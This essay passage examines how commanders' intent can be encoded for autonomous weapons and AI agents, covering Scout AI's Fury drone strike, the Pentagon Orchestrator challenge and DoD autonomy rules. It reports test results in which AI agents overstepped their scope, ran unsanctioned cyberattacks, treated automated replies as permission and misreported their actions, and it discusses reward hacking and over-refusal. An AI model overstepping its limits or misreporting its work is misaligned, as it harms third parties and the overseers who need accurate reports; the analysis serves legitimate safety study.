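- F (by 06:00): *brigade_across*
- G: not *attack_civilians*
- G: *in_neighbour_area* implies *permission*

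Each formula is true or false of a whole run, the sequence of situations from the start of the mission to its end. The first is true if the brigade is across at some moment up to 06:00. The second is true only if the run contains no attack on civilians. The third requires permission at every moment when a vehicle is in the neighbouring unit's area. Software can check a plan against the formulas before the mission starts and keep checking during it. It can detect a breach of an "always" rule as soon as it happens. But it cannot detect the failure of an "eventually" rule with no deadline while the mission continues, because success might still come later, so the formula has to include the deadline.

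The formula is precise only about how its terms relate to each other. *Attack_civilians* is either true or false in the formula, but at night a vehicle's camera and software might give an estimate of about 80% that a figure on the road is unarmed. Somebody has to decide how high that estimate must be for the figure to count as a civilian. *Permission* is also unclear when the neighbouring unit doesn't answer its radio. Silence counts as refusal in the formula, but the captain might not treat it that way. A proof that a plan obeys the rules therefore depends on the labels and the planner's model of the world, and either can be wrong.

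### Linking tasks to purposes

In the weighted formula, a purpose appears only as a number to minimise or a condition to reach. An ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, can record how a task is supposed to serve its purpose. A knowledge graph uses such relations to store particular facts, each made up of two items and the link between them. Onto4MAT, an ontology for teams of people and machines, takes this approach, as does some work under ASIMOV, a DARPA programme on the ethics of military autonomy.

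For the bridge, the staff might enter these facts:

- Holding the bridge *provides* a crossing point.
- A crossing point *enables* the brigade's crossing.
- The brigade's crossing *must precede* the arrival of the enemy reserves.
- A ford *is a kind of* crossing point.

A program can infer from these that the company is taking the bridge to provide a crossing point, and that a ford might provide one too, without anyone having entered "use the ford" as an alternative. The program can also display the chain of links behind a recommendation, so the commander can see which purpose it has inferred for a task. The staff could add the division's purposes to the same graph.

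A link in the graph can be true and still mislead the planner. A ford is a kind of crossing point, but a soldier on foot can use one where a 60-tonne tank perhaps cannot. The staff can add depth, riverbed and vehicle weight, but the slope of the banks also matters, as does how quickly they turn to mud after 50 vehicles. The graph also leaves out any purpose that nobody entered. If the brigade commander wanted the bridge partly for the supply trucks that would follow the next day, and nobody recorded this, the ford could meet the recorded purpose without meeting hers, and the data would not show the difference.

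### Orders in plain language

All these methods require someone to translate the commander's sentences into fields, settings, numbers or links. A language model can attempt this translation instead. The commander types or speaks an order, the model writes a plan, and either the same model or another program turns the plan into instructions for each vehicle.

Researchers were working towards this before current language models existed. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report on intent between people and robots (ARL, 2017) lists natural-language dialogue among its subjects. Its review of how people share intent has a separate section on the information they need beyond the commander's intent. A format with fixed fields has no place for most of that information. A language model may be able to supply some of it, because it has learned from a lot of text what people usually want when they ask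 for a bridge.

The model has an advantage over an order form because it brings some of what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent, at least the widely shared kind that comes from culture and published doctrine. It does not know a particular commander's preferences unless someone describes them. Her staff can see an empty field in a structured order, but they cannot easily tell when the model has filled a gap with a plausible guess, because it can state the guess as confidently as the facts. The model may also produce different plans from two wordings that mean the same thing to an officer.

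A sensible design would combine the model with some of the older methods. The model could draft the plan, a checker could test it against formulas for the prohibitions, and the commander could read a structured summary of the result. The checker would catch a plan that breaks a written rule, but the commander would have to notice if a plan followed every rule and still served the wrong purpose.

### The Fury demonstration

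The most detailed public example of a plain-language order to armed machines comes from Scout AI, a company founded in California in 2024. In February 2026, it released a film of its planning software, Fury Orchestrator, directing one uncrewed ground vehicle and several drones in central California (Scout AI, 2026). *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots*, an article about the company, quotes an example command: "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation".

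Someone entered the order into Fury, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, wrote the plan. According to the company, the software submitted the plan to the commander for approval before acting on it. The large model then passed tasks to smaller models of around 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones, according to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Each smaller model sent commands to the software that steers or flies its machine. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, which found the target, an unarmed truck used for testing. One drone flew into it and detonated an explosive charge.

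Fury gave each vehicle its task in natural language. It also read the technical documentation for each type of vehicle and generated instructions in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. The plain-language order still became structured data, but a language model filled in the fields instead of an officer. Scout AI says the software also enforced limits on timing, priorities, phases and authorities across the fleet, and adjusted the tasks once a drone had identified the truck.

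Accounts of the human role differ in emphasis. The company's February announcement describes a human operator in the loop for supervision. Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention". Scout AI (2026) called the mission "fully autonomous" when it raised $100 million in April. These descriptions are compatible if the commander approved the plan and then watched while the software decided when the drone should strike. But a commander who approves only the plan can't take account of what is around the truck at the moment of the strike.

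Approving the plan works like a backbrief and has the same weakness. The commander can catch a misreading, such as the wrong airfield, but learns little about what the system will do if the plan fails. Passing tasks from a large model to smaller ones also resembles a chain of command, where Colonel Horn's long briefing shrank to three lines within two levels. A tester could compare the first order with the last instruction to measure whether details disappear between models in the same way.

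The quoted order also barely tested whether the system could act on intent. It specifies a target, a colour, a distance, a direction and a report to send back, but gives no reason for destroying the truck, so the software never had to choose between the task and its purpose. A harder test would tell the system that the truck is jamming the brigade's radios and then have the jamming stop before the drones arrive. The film shows that the company's software can turn a short command into coordinated movement by different machines. That is a considerable engineering achievement, but a much smaller step towards mission command than the company's phrase "mission intent" suggests.

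A staged company test also leaves the failure rate unknown. Scout AI chose the site, the target and the film it released, and one successful run cannot show how many attempts failed or what would happen with two blue trucks, a family beside the target or a jammed link. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* (2026), which worked from the company's material, describes an imagined case in which such software fabricates a plan and insists on it while the commander shouts for it to stop. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official quoted by Jacobs, supports military use of AI but says it is difficult to verify that these models behave reliably. Scout AI's co-founder Collin Otis says that Fury is designed to follow defined rules of engagement. A strike on an unarmed test truck is poor evidence for that, because the rules matter most when a target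 is doubtful. The company expected to need at least another year of development before the system was ready for deployment.

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon wants several companies to build software of this kind. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from commercial firms, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) describes the product as a layer that translates a commander's intent, which could be given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution. The U.S. Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for uncrewed forces, are jointly sponsoring the challenge.

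Applicants had until 25 January to enter. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes guidance requiring selected companies to begin testing within ten days of hearing the result, with harder stages to follow over about six months. Companies that fail a stage drop out, and those that succeed can move directly to further contracts.

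Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, asked for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His list would make a good set of fields. The desired effects come close to describing an end state, but the list omits the commander's reason for wanting them. Donovan also wanted the human to understand at all times what the system is doing and why, which is hard when one person directs many vehicles at once.

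The guidance includes sample orders. One tells five craft to form an echelon to the left, which is effectively a play. The other tells the vehicles to hold position, conserve battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". That gives them a default, a priority and a trigger, but no instruction for what to do when the trigger occurs. A sailor would probably know from the rest of the operation whether to withdraw, raise the alarm or block the way. Software has to get the answer from another part of its configuration, or guess. It also needs a definition of "threat" that excludes harmless vessels such as fishing boats.

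Under DIU's guidance, the orchestrator has to work when links come and go, and may eventually have to run without any connection to remote servers. It must also show operators realistically what they can still reach and what the vehicles are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This requirement is valuable because an operator who sees a plan on a screen may believe she can still change it, when the vehicles stopped receiving her orders several minutes ago.

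In a simpler, related Pentagon experiment on 8 January, called Swarm Forge, one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The software company Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. A person therefore made the hardest decision, which was what to attack, and the machines worked out how to coordinate.

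The Orchestrator competition has since moved into live testing, and the Pentagon plans to publish the results when it ends. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* (2026), evaluators consider whether a product reduces the operator's workload and whether it can bring different uncrewed systems together. A product could do well on both and still misinterpret its commander's intent, which a test like Shattuck and Woods's could reveal.

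### The bridge order, written twice

Suppose the brigade commander sends a machine company of 12 ground vehicles and several drones to the river. Her staff could base the configuration on the task, "occupy this grid square by 06:00", or on something closer to the purpose, "brigade across by 06:00". The numbers below are invented, but any working configuration would have to include similar ones.

| Field | "Occupy this grid square by 06:00" | "Brigade across by 06:00" |
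|---|---|---|
| Objective | At least 10 ground vehicles inside the square that contains the bridge | Every vehicle in the brigade on the far bank |
| Area | The square and the company's own area | Any crossing point in the company's area; the neighbour's area only with permission |
| Time | Vehicles in place by 06:00 | Last brigade vehicle across by 06:00 |
| Priorities | Arrive on time, then limit losses, then save battery | Open a crossing, then limit the brigade's losses, then the company's |
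| Prohibitions | Never attack civilians; never fire without human approval; never cross the boundary | The same rules on civilians and firing; never enter the neighbour's area without permission; never drive through people on a road |
| Thresholds | Treat a person as a civilian unless the software is at least 95% sure otherwise | The same, and treat a crossing as usable only if it can carry 60 vehicles an hour |
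| Fallback | If one route closes, try another; if the link fails, continue to the square | If no crossing is usable, stop short of the river and report; if the link fails, search until 05:30 and then hold |

The first version is easy to check, because a satellite position for each vehicle shows whether the company has succeeded. But under that version the company would succeed even if the bridge had been destroyed, while the second version would require another crossing.

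The second version is better, but it needs far more information. The planner must have data on how many vehicles the brigade has, how heavy they are, and how quickly they can reach a different crossing. It also has to predict what the rest of the brigade will do, because 12 machines cannot put a brigade across a river alone. Stating the purpose shortens an order to a human subordinate, who can work out the details, but it lengthens an order written as a configuration with fixed fields, because someone has to define everything the purpose depends on.

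Even the second version gets the time wrong, because it applies the company's deadline for seizing the bridge to the whole brigade's crossing, which is much harder to achieve. It also leaves out the enemy reserves, which are the reason for the deadline. A more faithful objective would be "brigade across before the reserves arrive", but nobody knows when they will arrive. The staff would have to supply an estimate and a rule for updating it, or write down a clock time as a proxy for the real purpose.

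A field for assumptions would help. Hepworth and colleagues note that an intent statement can include constraints, limitations, assumptions and resources. The staff could enter that the bridge is standing and that the reserves are at least two hours away, and the drones could check the bridge on arrival. The staff would be less likely to enter that the road to the ford is free of refugees, because they never considered whether it was.

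### Judgments without a field

Some of what the captain had to judge, such as the depth of the ford and the number of people on the road, could become fields in the configuration once somebody had thought of them. Other fields would be easy to create but hard to fill in. For example, the commander could supply a curve showing how the value of a crossing falls between 06:00 and 07:30, but the curve depends on the distance to the reserves, which the captain estimates from gunfire, tracks and what people on the road tell him.

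Risk is a similar problem. Colonel Horn's chapter in Stouffer and Farley includes acceptable risk in its definition of commander's intent. A configuration can set this as a maximum number of lost vehicles, but the captain also distinguishes between risks that might have the same number. To him, losing four vehicles while opening the ford is different from losing four because he trusted a ford the enemy had left open as a trap.

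His suspicion of a trap has no obvious field. The staff could add one for the probability of an ambush, but the useful step was to ask why the ford was still open. His decision to call the commander has no obvious field either. A threshold can make the system report any delay over 20 minutes, but the captain also considers whether she can do anything about the delay, what else she is dealing with, and whether she would rather hear an uncertain report now or a reliable one in ten minutes.

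The second configuration forbids driving through people on a road, which protects the refugees from the vehicles. It does not cover blocking their escape or drawing fire onto them, and it does not specify how long the commander would hold up a brigade to avoid either. The captain may know this from having served under her. Neither version has a field for recording that the objective itself is a mistake, or that an order is wrong even though it breaks none of the listed prohibitions.

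A language model that received her intent as a paragraph, along with the fields, might do better on several of these points. It could plausibly raise the possibility of a trap, since military history contains many of them. It could also estimate how much delay a typical commander would accept for the sake of refugees. Not knowing her personally might matter less than expected, since longer service together showed no clear benefit in Shattuck and Woods's small experiment. But the vehicles would then be acting on an estimate of what a typical commander would want, not on an order she had given.

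She can reduce the guessing before the mission by asking the planner how it would respond to hypothetical events, as Shattuck and Woods suggested doing with officers. When an answer surprises her, she can add a field or a sentence to the configuration. She can ask software hundreds of these questions in an evening, far more than she could reasonably ask a captain. She still has to think of the questions, though, and she may not think to ask about refugees on the road to a ford.

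## What a system does when the plan no longer fits

At 04:30 the 12 vehicles and their drones reach the river. The bridge is down and the link to the brigade commander has failed. The ford is open, but refugees fill the road to it. What the company does next depends on whether its software is a fixed script, a planner that maximises a score or a language-model agent.

### Three systems at the river

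A fixed script is a list of steps and conditions that programmers wrote in advance. Under the first configuration, "occupy this grid square by 06:00", it drives the vehicles to the square, checks that at least ten are inside, and reports success even though the bridge is ruined. If a step is impossible, such as driving onto the bridge deck, the vehicles stop at the bank or keep trying until a timer runs out. A script has the advantage of being predictable, since anyone who has read it knows what it will do. But it will do nothing about the refugees, because nobody wrote a step for them.

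A planner that maximises a weighted score will at least consider the ford. Suppose the staff made a successful crossing worth 10 points and told the planner to subtract *w* points for each civilian casualty it expects. It estimates that the ford has a 0.8 probability of success and will cost two civilian casualties, from the vehicles themselves and the enemy fire they draw. Trying to use what is left of the bridge has a 0.1 probability of success and will harm no civilians. The company would lose the same number of vehicles either way, so its own losses drop out of the comparison:

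- ford: 0.8 × 10 − 2*w* = 8 − 2*w*
- bridge: 0.1 × 10 = 1

The two scores are equal when *w* is 3.5. Below that, the planner sends the company through the refugees to the ford, and above it, the company stays at the bridge. At 3.5, one civilian casualty has the same weight as 35 percentage points of the chance of success. One staff officer might have entered 3 and another 4, each considering it a reasonable middle value, and the company would have ended up in different places.

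The estimates matter as much as the weight. If the drones undercount the people on the road and the planner's estimate is one casualty, the tipping point rises to 7. If the estimate is four, it falls to 1.75. Suppose the commander carefully chose a weight of 5. With the correct estimate of two casualties, the ford scores −2 and the vehicles stay where they are. With the mistaken estimate of one, it scores 3 and they go. The counting error in the camera software has changed the decision, even though her weight is the same. An expected value also doesn't show how the harm is spread, since two certain casualties and a one-in-ten chance of 20 get the same score.

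The planner's behaviour is also strange when *w* is above 3.5. It commits the company to a plan that fails nine times out of ten, because that plan scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. A captain whose best lawful option was that poor would look for another. He might send two vehicles ahead to lead the refugees off the road, then use the ford. Suppose the delay cuts the probability of success to 0.7, but clearing the road lowers expected casualties to 0.2. The score is then 7 − 0.2*w*, which is higher than the score for going straight to the ford when *w* is above about 0.56, and higher than the score for the bridge until *w* reaches 30. The planner would therefore choose this plan whether the staff typed 3 or 4. But it can do so only if somebody has already included guiding people off a road among the actions it can combine.

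A language-model agent given the commander's intent as a written paragraph might come up with the third plan unprompted. Of the three systems, it is the most like the captain.

The agent can also make mistakes that the other two cannot. For example, if the configuration requires permission to enter the neighbouring unit's area, the agent might radio the neighbour and treat an automatic acknowledgement as permission. It might also push people off the road into the fields because the rule only mentions driving through them. A script would never do either, because it does not look for ways round an obstacle.

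### Why every configuration has gaps

The staff could add rules for automatic acknowledgements and for pushing people off roads, but other situations would still have no rule. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a river crossing can combine in more than a million ways, and most of the facts that matter have more than two possible values.

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts for decades. Their ideal is the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what a person working for someone else will receive for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the two parties perfectly, but it is almost never possible to write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

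Most of those reasons apply at the river. People cannot imagine every circumstance, and nobody on the staff pictured refugees. Thinking takes time, and an officer who might have listed the ways a riverbank can fail had one evening and other work to do. Some things are hard to describe in terms that a judge or a program could verify, such as the captain's sense that the enemy left the ford open too conveniently. Sometimes it is sensible to leave a gap on purpose because better information will arrive later, as with the distance to the enemy reserves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in a system's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

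Contracts work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention rotten peas, yet neither party thinks the buyer has to pay for them. The gaps in a mission order are filled by the captain's training, the law and what he knows of his commander. But the captain has to decide by dawn, while a court rules on a contract months later, with evidence and time to consider it.

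When a configuration doesn't cover a situation, the software falls back on its default behavior. A script keeps running, a planner picks the highest-scoring option available, and a language-model agent guesses.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the comparison with contracts is imperfect, because employees have interests of their own and need a reason to put their employer's first, while a machine starts with only the goal its designers gave it. But once that goal differs from what people actually want, a capable system will act much like an employee exploiting a badly drafted contract. They cite a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. "At least 10 ground vehicles inside the square" could also be satisfied without achieving what the commander wanted.

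A 2018 paper proposed that researchers build AI that can use the surrounding law and custom to interpret an incomplete instruction, as people do. Language models now do some of this, but it is unclear how far anyone can rely on how they fill the gaps.

### Stop, or ask the operator

If the configuration cannot cover everything, designers can at least specify what the system does when its instructions don't cover a situation. The main rule for American weapons is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Testing has to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

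The directive refers to intent in two other places. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that how a weapon selects and engages targets, together with how the military plans to use it, accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, consistent with commander and operator intent. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

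The glossary does not define intent, however, and in all three places the word only sets a limit on what the weapon may do. The weapon must stay within what the commander wanted, but it does not have to find another way to achieve her purpose. This is a sensible requirement for a weapon, but mission command requires much more of a captain.

The rule also covers only part of the problem at the river. It governs the use of force, so it would apply if the vehicles were firing at an enemy position by the ford and the fight moved outside their area, but it would not govern the choice between the bridge and the ford. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to a column of unarmed trucks that trapped the refugees on the road.

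Stop-or-ask is weakest when communications fail, because nobody can answer and the system can only stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the expected military use of lethal autonomous weapons as operating where communications are degraded or denied. An army would therefore buy such a weapon largely for places where asking does not work. The Defense Department's directive does list degraded communications, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. It addresses them through testing and design, but does not change the choice between stopping and asking.

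The consequences of stopping depend on the machine. A drone that breaks off an attack can often try again. Twelve vehicles that halt on an open riverbank at dawn are exposed to attack, and the brigade behind them cannot cross. An enemy who learns that a weapon stops when it loses its link also has an easy way to stop it. The directive says that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon designed to stop at every doubt would not meet the directive's aim.

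Another weakness of stopping, which even a perfect radio would not fix, is that the system has to detect that it has departed from the commander's intentions. A planner that has misidentified refugees as soldiers would detect no departure from the plan. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a less obvious hypothetical. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover and the formation no longer exists. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the commander's choice of that formation still allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Software that simply matches tank shapes would not detect that anything had changed.

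Some weapons can already keep working without a link to their operators. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, according to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens before any loss of signal, and each drone could then adjust its flight path and carry on if the signal dropped. The targets were on airfields. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets with no operator, though that description comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

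A commander can give better instructions than simply to stop. In the second configuration for the bridge, the vehicles were to search for a crossing until 05:30 and then hold, which keeps them useful without letting them do anything that could hurt anyone. She could also name a place to withdraw to, or forbid firing but permit scouting once the link fails. These decisions depend on the mission, so she has to make them herself rather than rely on the directive. The January 2023 text of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it may change soon because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review it.

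### Agents that go beyond their orders

Autonomous systems differ in how much they interpret a commander's intent, though people sometimes describe machines as subordinates that follow it exactly, without interpreting it. That description is true of a script, though the script follows its programmers' reading of the intent. A planner is harder to classify. It has no step for working out what the commander meant, but its estimates and labels involve some interpretation, as when it classifies a figure on the road as a civilian. The description is wrong for a language-model agent, which has to work out what its instructions mean before it can act on them. Recent tests show that such an agent may settle on a reading its operators would reject.

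The clearest results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In September 2026 it reported on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable released model. AISI gave the model security-testing tasks in a simulated environment and watched for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed one in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

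Unclear instructions explain only some of this. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The agent that pushed refugees off the road because no rule mentioned pushing followed the same reasoning.

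Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. That reading is understandable, because a commander who tells a captain to use his best judgment does give him authority. Astra's mistake was to accept the phrase from a source that could not grant authority, and to treat it as lifting a limit set by the original instructions. A good captain who got the same automated reply would know that he still had to decide for himself, within his existing orders.

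AISI switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks for these tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) says they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The model's actions harmed no real system. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The situations were also designed to bring out this failure, so the figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

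Similar things have happened outside simulations. In a cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI, quoted by SecurityBrief UK, explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective.

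OpenAI's account of AISI's testing shows how a gap in an order can contribute. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI had also connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools. It intended them to attack only the simulated networks, but most of the internet appears to have been on neither list. Most human testers would have known without being told that a stranger's website was off limits.

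OpenAI disputes that its newer model behaves worse, and its safety overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both claims could be right, because a model might overstep less often across a wide range of ordinary tasks but more often in cases that testers modelled on earlier incidents. The second kind of case matters more to a commander, who needs the system's judgment mainly when something unusual has happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also concedes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

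OpenAI took its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, more seriously, and in late September it dropped the planned October release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). For military use, inaccurate reporting may be the worse fault. A commander can tolerate a captain who departs from the plan because he reports what he did and she adjusts everyone else's orders to fit. If his report is false, she will base those orders on something that never happened.

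The same model had become better at not stopping before a task was finished, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described the balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope as difficult. Armies have struggled with that balance for as long as they have asked for disciplined initiative. The U.S. Army tried to set it with its old warning that it would censure inaction more harshly than an error of judgment. One model is not enough to prove that training a system to persist also trains it to overstep, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it dropped the release.

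OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had cut off their internet access before doing so. A closed environment is a strong safeguard during training, but a military agent can't operate in one because it has to communicate with vehicles, drones and neighbouring units.

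All these tests involved computer security rather than warfare, but the tasks resemble military ones more than most office work does, because the agents were allowed to attack certain targets and were supposed to leave everything else alone.

### Tests on the law of war

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models directly on military decisions, scoring how well they complied with the law of war in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, scored 31.0%. Models that were better at identifying which legal constraints applied also complied with them more often. Even the strong models sometimes misjudged whether an attack was proportionate when tactical objectives competed, a problem similar to that of the refugees and the ford.

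The low score matters because a model with 3 billion parameters can run on a vehicle's own computer, while the largest models usually need a data centre and a working link to it. If the link fails, the smaller model aboard has to deal with the refugees by itself. The system's legal judgment could therefore be worst when nobody can correct it. Scout AI's Fury also runs its smaller models on the vehicles, though a test of other models can't show how well Fury would perform.

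Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models broke the rule that forces must distinguish civilian from military targets, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are dated, but the fourfold spread is still informative. Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A procurement office could make that choice without noticing, as could a staff officer typing a value for *w*.

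A model can also fail by refusing to help. *WARBENCH* found that refusing military requests was no indication of lawfulness. Opus 4.6 refused only 8.1% of queries and had the best legal score. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the U.S. Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of them outright. The paper argues that many of the refused questions are legitimate and that military models should never refuse. It is right that refusals make a model less useful, since a captain who would not discuss explosives could not advise anyone about a demolished bridge. But refusals triggered by the subject of a question are poor evidence of how a model would respond to an unlawful order.

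These scores measure lawfulness and willingness to answer. They don't measure whether a model served a particular commander's purpose, as Shattuck and Woods tried to do with officers, so a model could score 100% on lawfulness by not moving the brigade across the river, even if the commander needed it there.

### When every machine makes the same mistake

Suppose an army sends 100 companies to 100 rivers instead of one company to one river. Human captains would misjudge only some of the fords, but if every company runs the same model and configuration, a mistake in one may appear in all of them.

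Say each company estimates the probability that it can cross at its ford, and that its estimates are typically off by 0.2. In statistical terms the error has a standard deviation *s* of 0.2, and its variance is *s*². Let *r* be the correlation between any two companies' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error is the sum of *n* variances, each *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

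variance = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With 100 companies, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of the average error | Number of independent companies that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | about 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

When the companies' errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the army's average estimate is ten times more reliable than any single company's. But 100 companies are no better informed than one if their errors are identical. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit, and adding more companies then hardly helps, because the standard deviation of the average can't fall below about 0.063.

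The planner shows how this affects decisions. If *w* is 3, the planner chooses the ford whenever it estimates the probability of success at more than 0.7. The true probability is 0.8 at every river, so every company should use its ford. If the errors follow a bell curve, each company has about a 31% chance of underestimating by more than 0.1 and choosing the ruined bridge. With independent errors, around 31 of the 100 companies choose the bridge, and the army still has most of its crossings. With identical errors, there is a 69% chance that all 100 get across and a 31% chance that none do. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but only identical errors could lose the whole campaign at once.

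Neither extreme is realistic. Officers share schools, doctrine and habits, so their errors are correlated too, as the three like-minded subordinates in Murphy's Australian exercise suggest. Machines running the same software still use different cameras at different rivers, so *r* stays below 1 for errors caused by mud on a lens. But it will be close to 1 for errors caused by the model or the configuration, such as a wrong weight or a failure to account for refugees.

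A false statement in the instructions can have the same effect. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached real systems during security tests. In all four, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests. If an army's staff wrongly told 100 machine companies that no civilians remained in the area, every company would start with the same error, and comparing their reports might not expose it.

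Sharing software does let engineers correct an error everywhere at once, whereas nobody can retrain 100 captains overnight. But someone has to notice the error first, and the companies can't receive the correction while the enemy is jamming their links.

An army could also lower the correlation by buying models from several developers, though this would require more testing and make cooperation between units less predictable. It would help more with faults peculiar to one model than with faults the models share. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried, at least sometimes, to reach its goal by an out-of-scope or prohibited action.

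## Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Armies test equipment and withdraw it if it fails, but they train subordinates, brief them and hold them to account. A language-model agent that interprets its orders, and sometimes oversteps them, fits neither practice well. Several writers have examined which principles of mission command a machine could meet, and they disagree about what the answers mean.

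### Two assessments of the seven principles

In May 2020, Robert Bunker, a security scholar at the U.S. Army War College, examined whether armed robots could meet the Army's seven principles of mission command. The Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), which published his paper, quotes him as writing that mission command is "solely focused on humans waging war". Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, explains that Bunker answered with a full yes only for principles that programmers could turn into an algorithm and that had no emotional content.

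Hepworth and colleagues reconsidered six of his seven verdicts in April 2026, leaving out competence.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict, 2020 | Revised verdict, 2026 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed | Bunker: a machine can perform a task effectively |
| Mutual trust | No | No | Both: a machine cannot trust a person in return |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes ("functional confidence") | Bunker: a machine can follow logic but not morality. 2026: a working model of the mission is enough |
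| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Bunker: only when the problem has a clear mathematical definition. 2026: intent gives software its goals and limits |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Bunker: as for intent. 2026: an objective without a method suits planning software |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes ("functionally bounded") | Bunker: as for intent. 2026: a machine can solve local problems within set limits |
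| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Both: a machine can calculate the possible outcomes |

Four verdicts moved from "yes and no" to "yes", partly because the technology improved. Bunker's examples of machines beating people were chess, Go and poker, and he expected machines to make much worse decisions than people in anything as disorderly as a battle. Current language models can at least attempt problems that nobody has defined mathematically.

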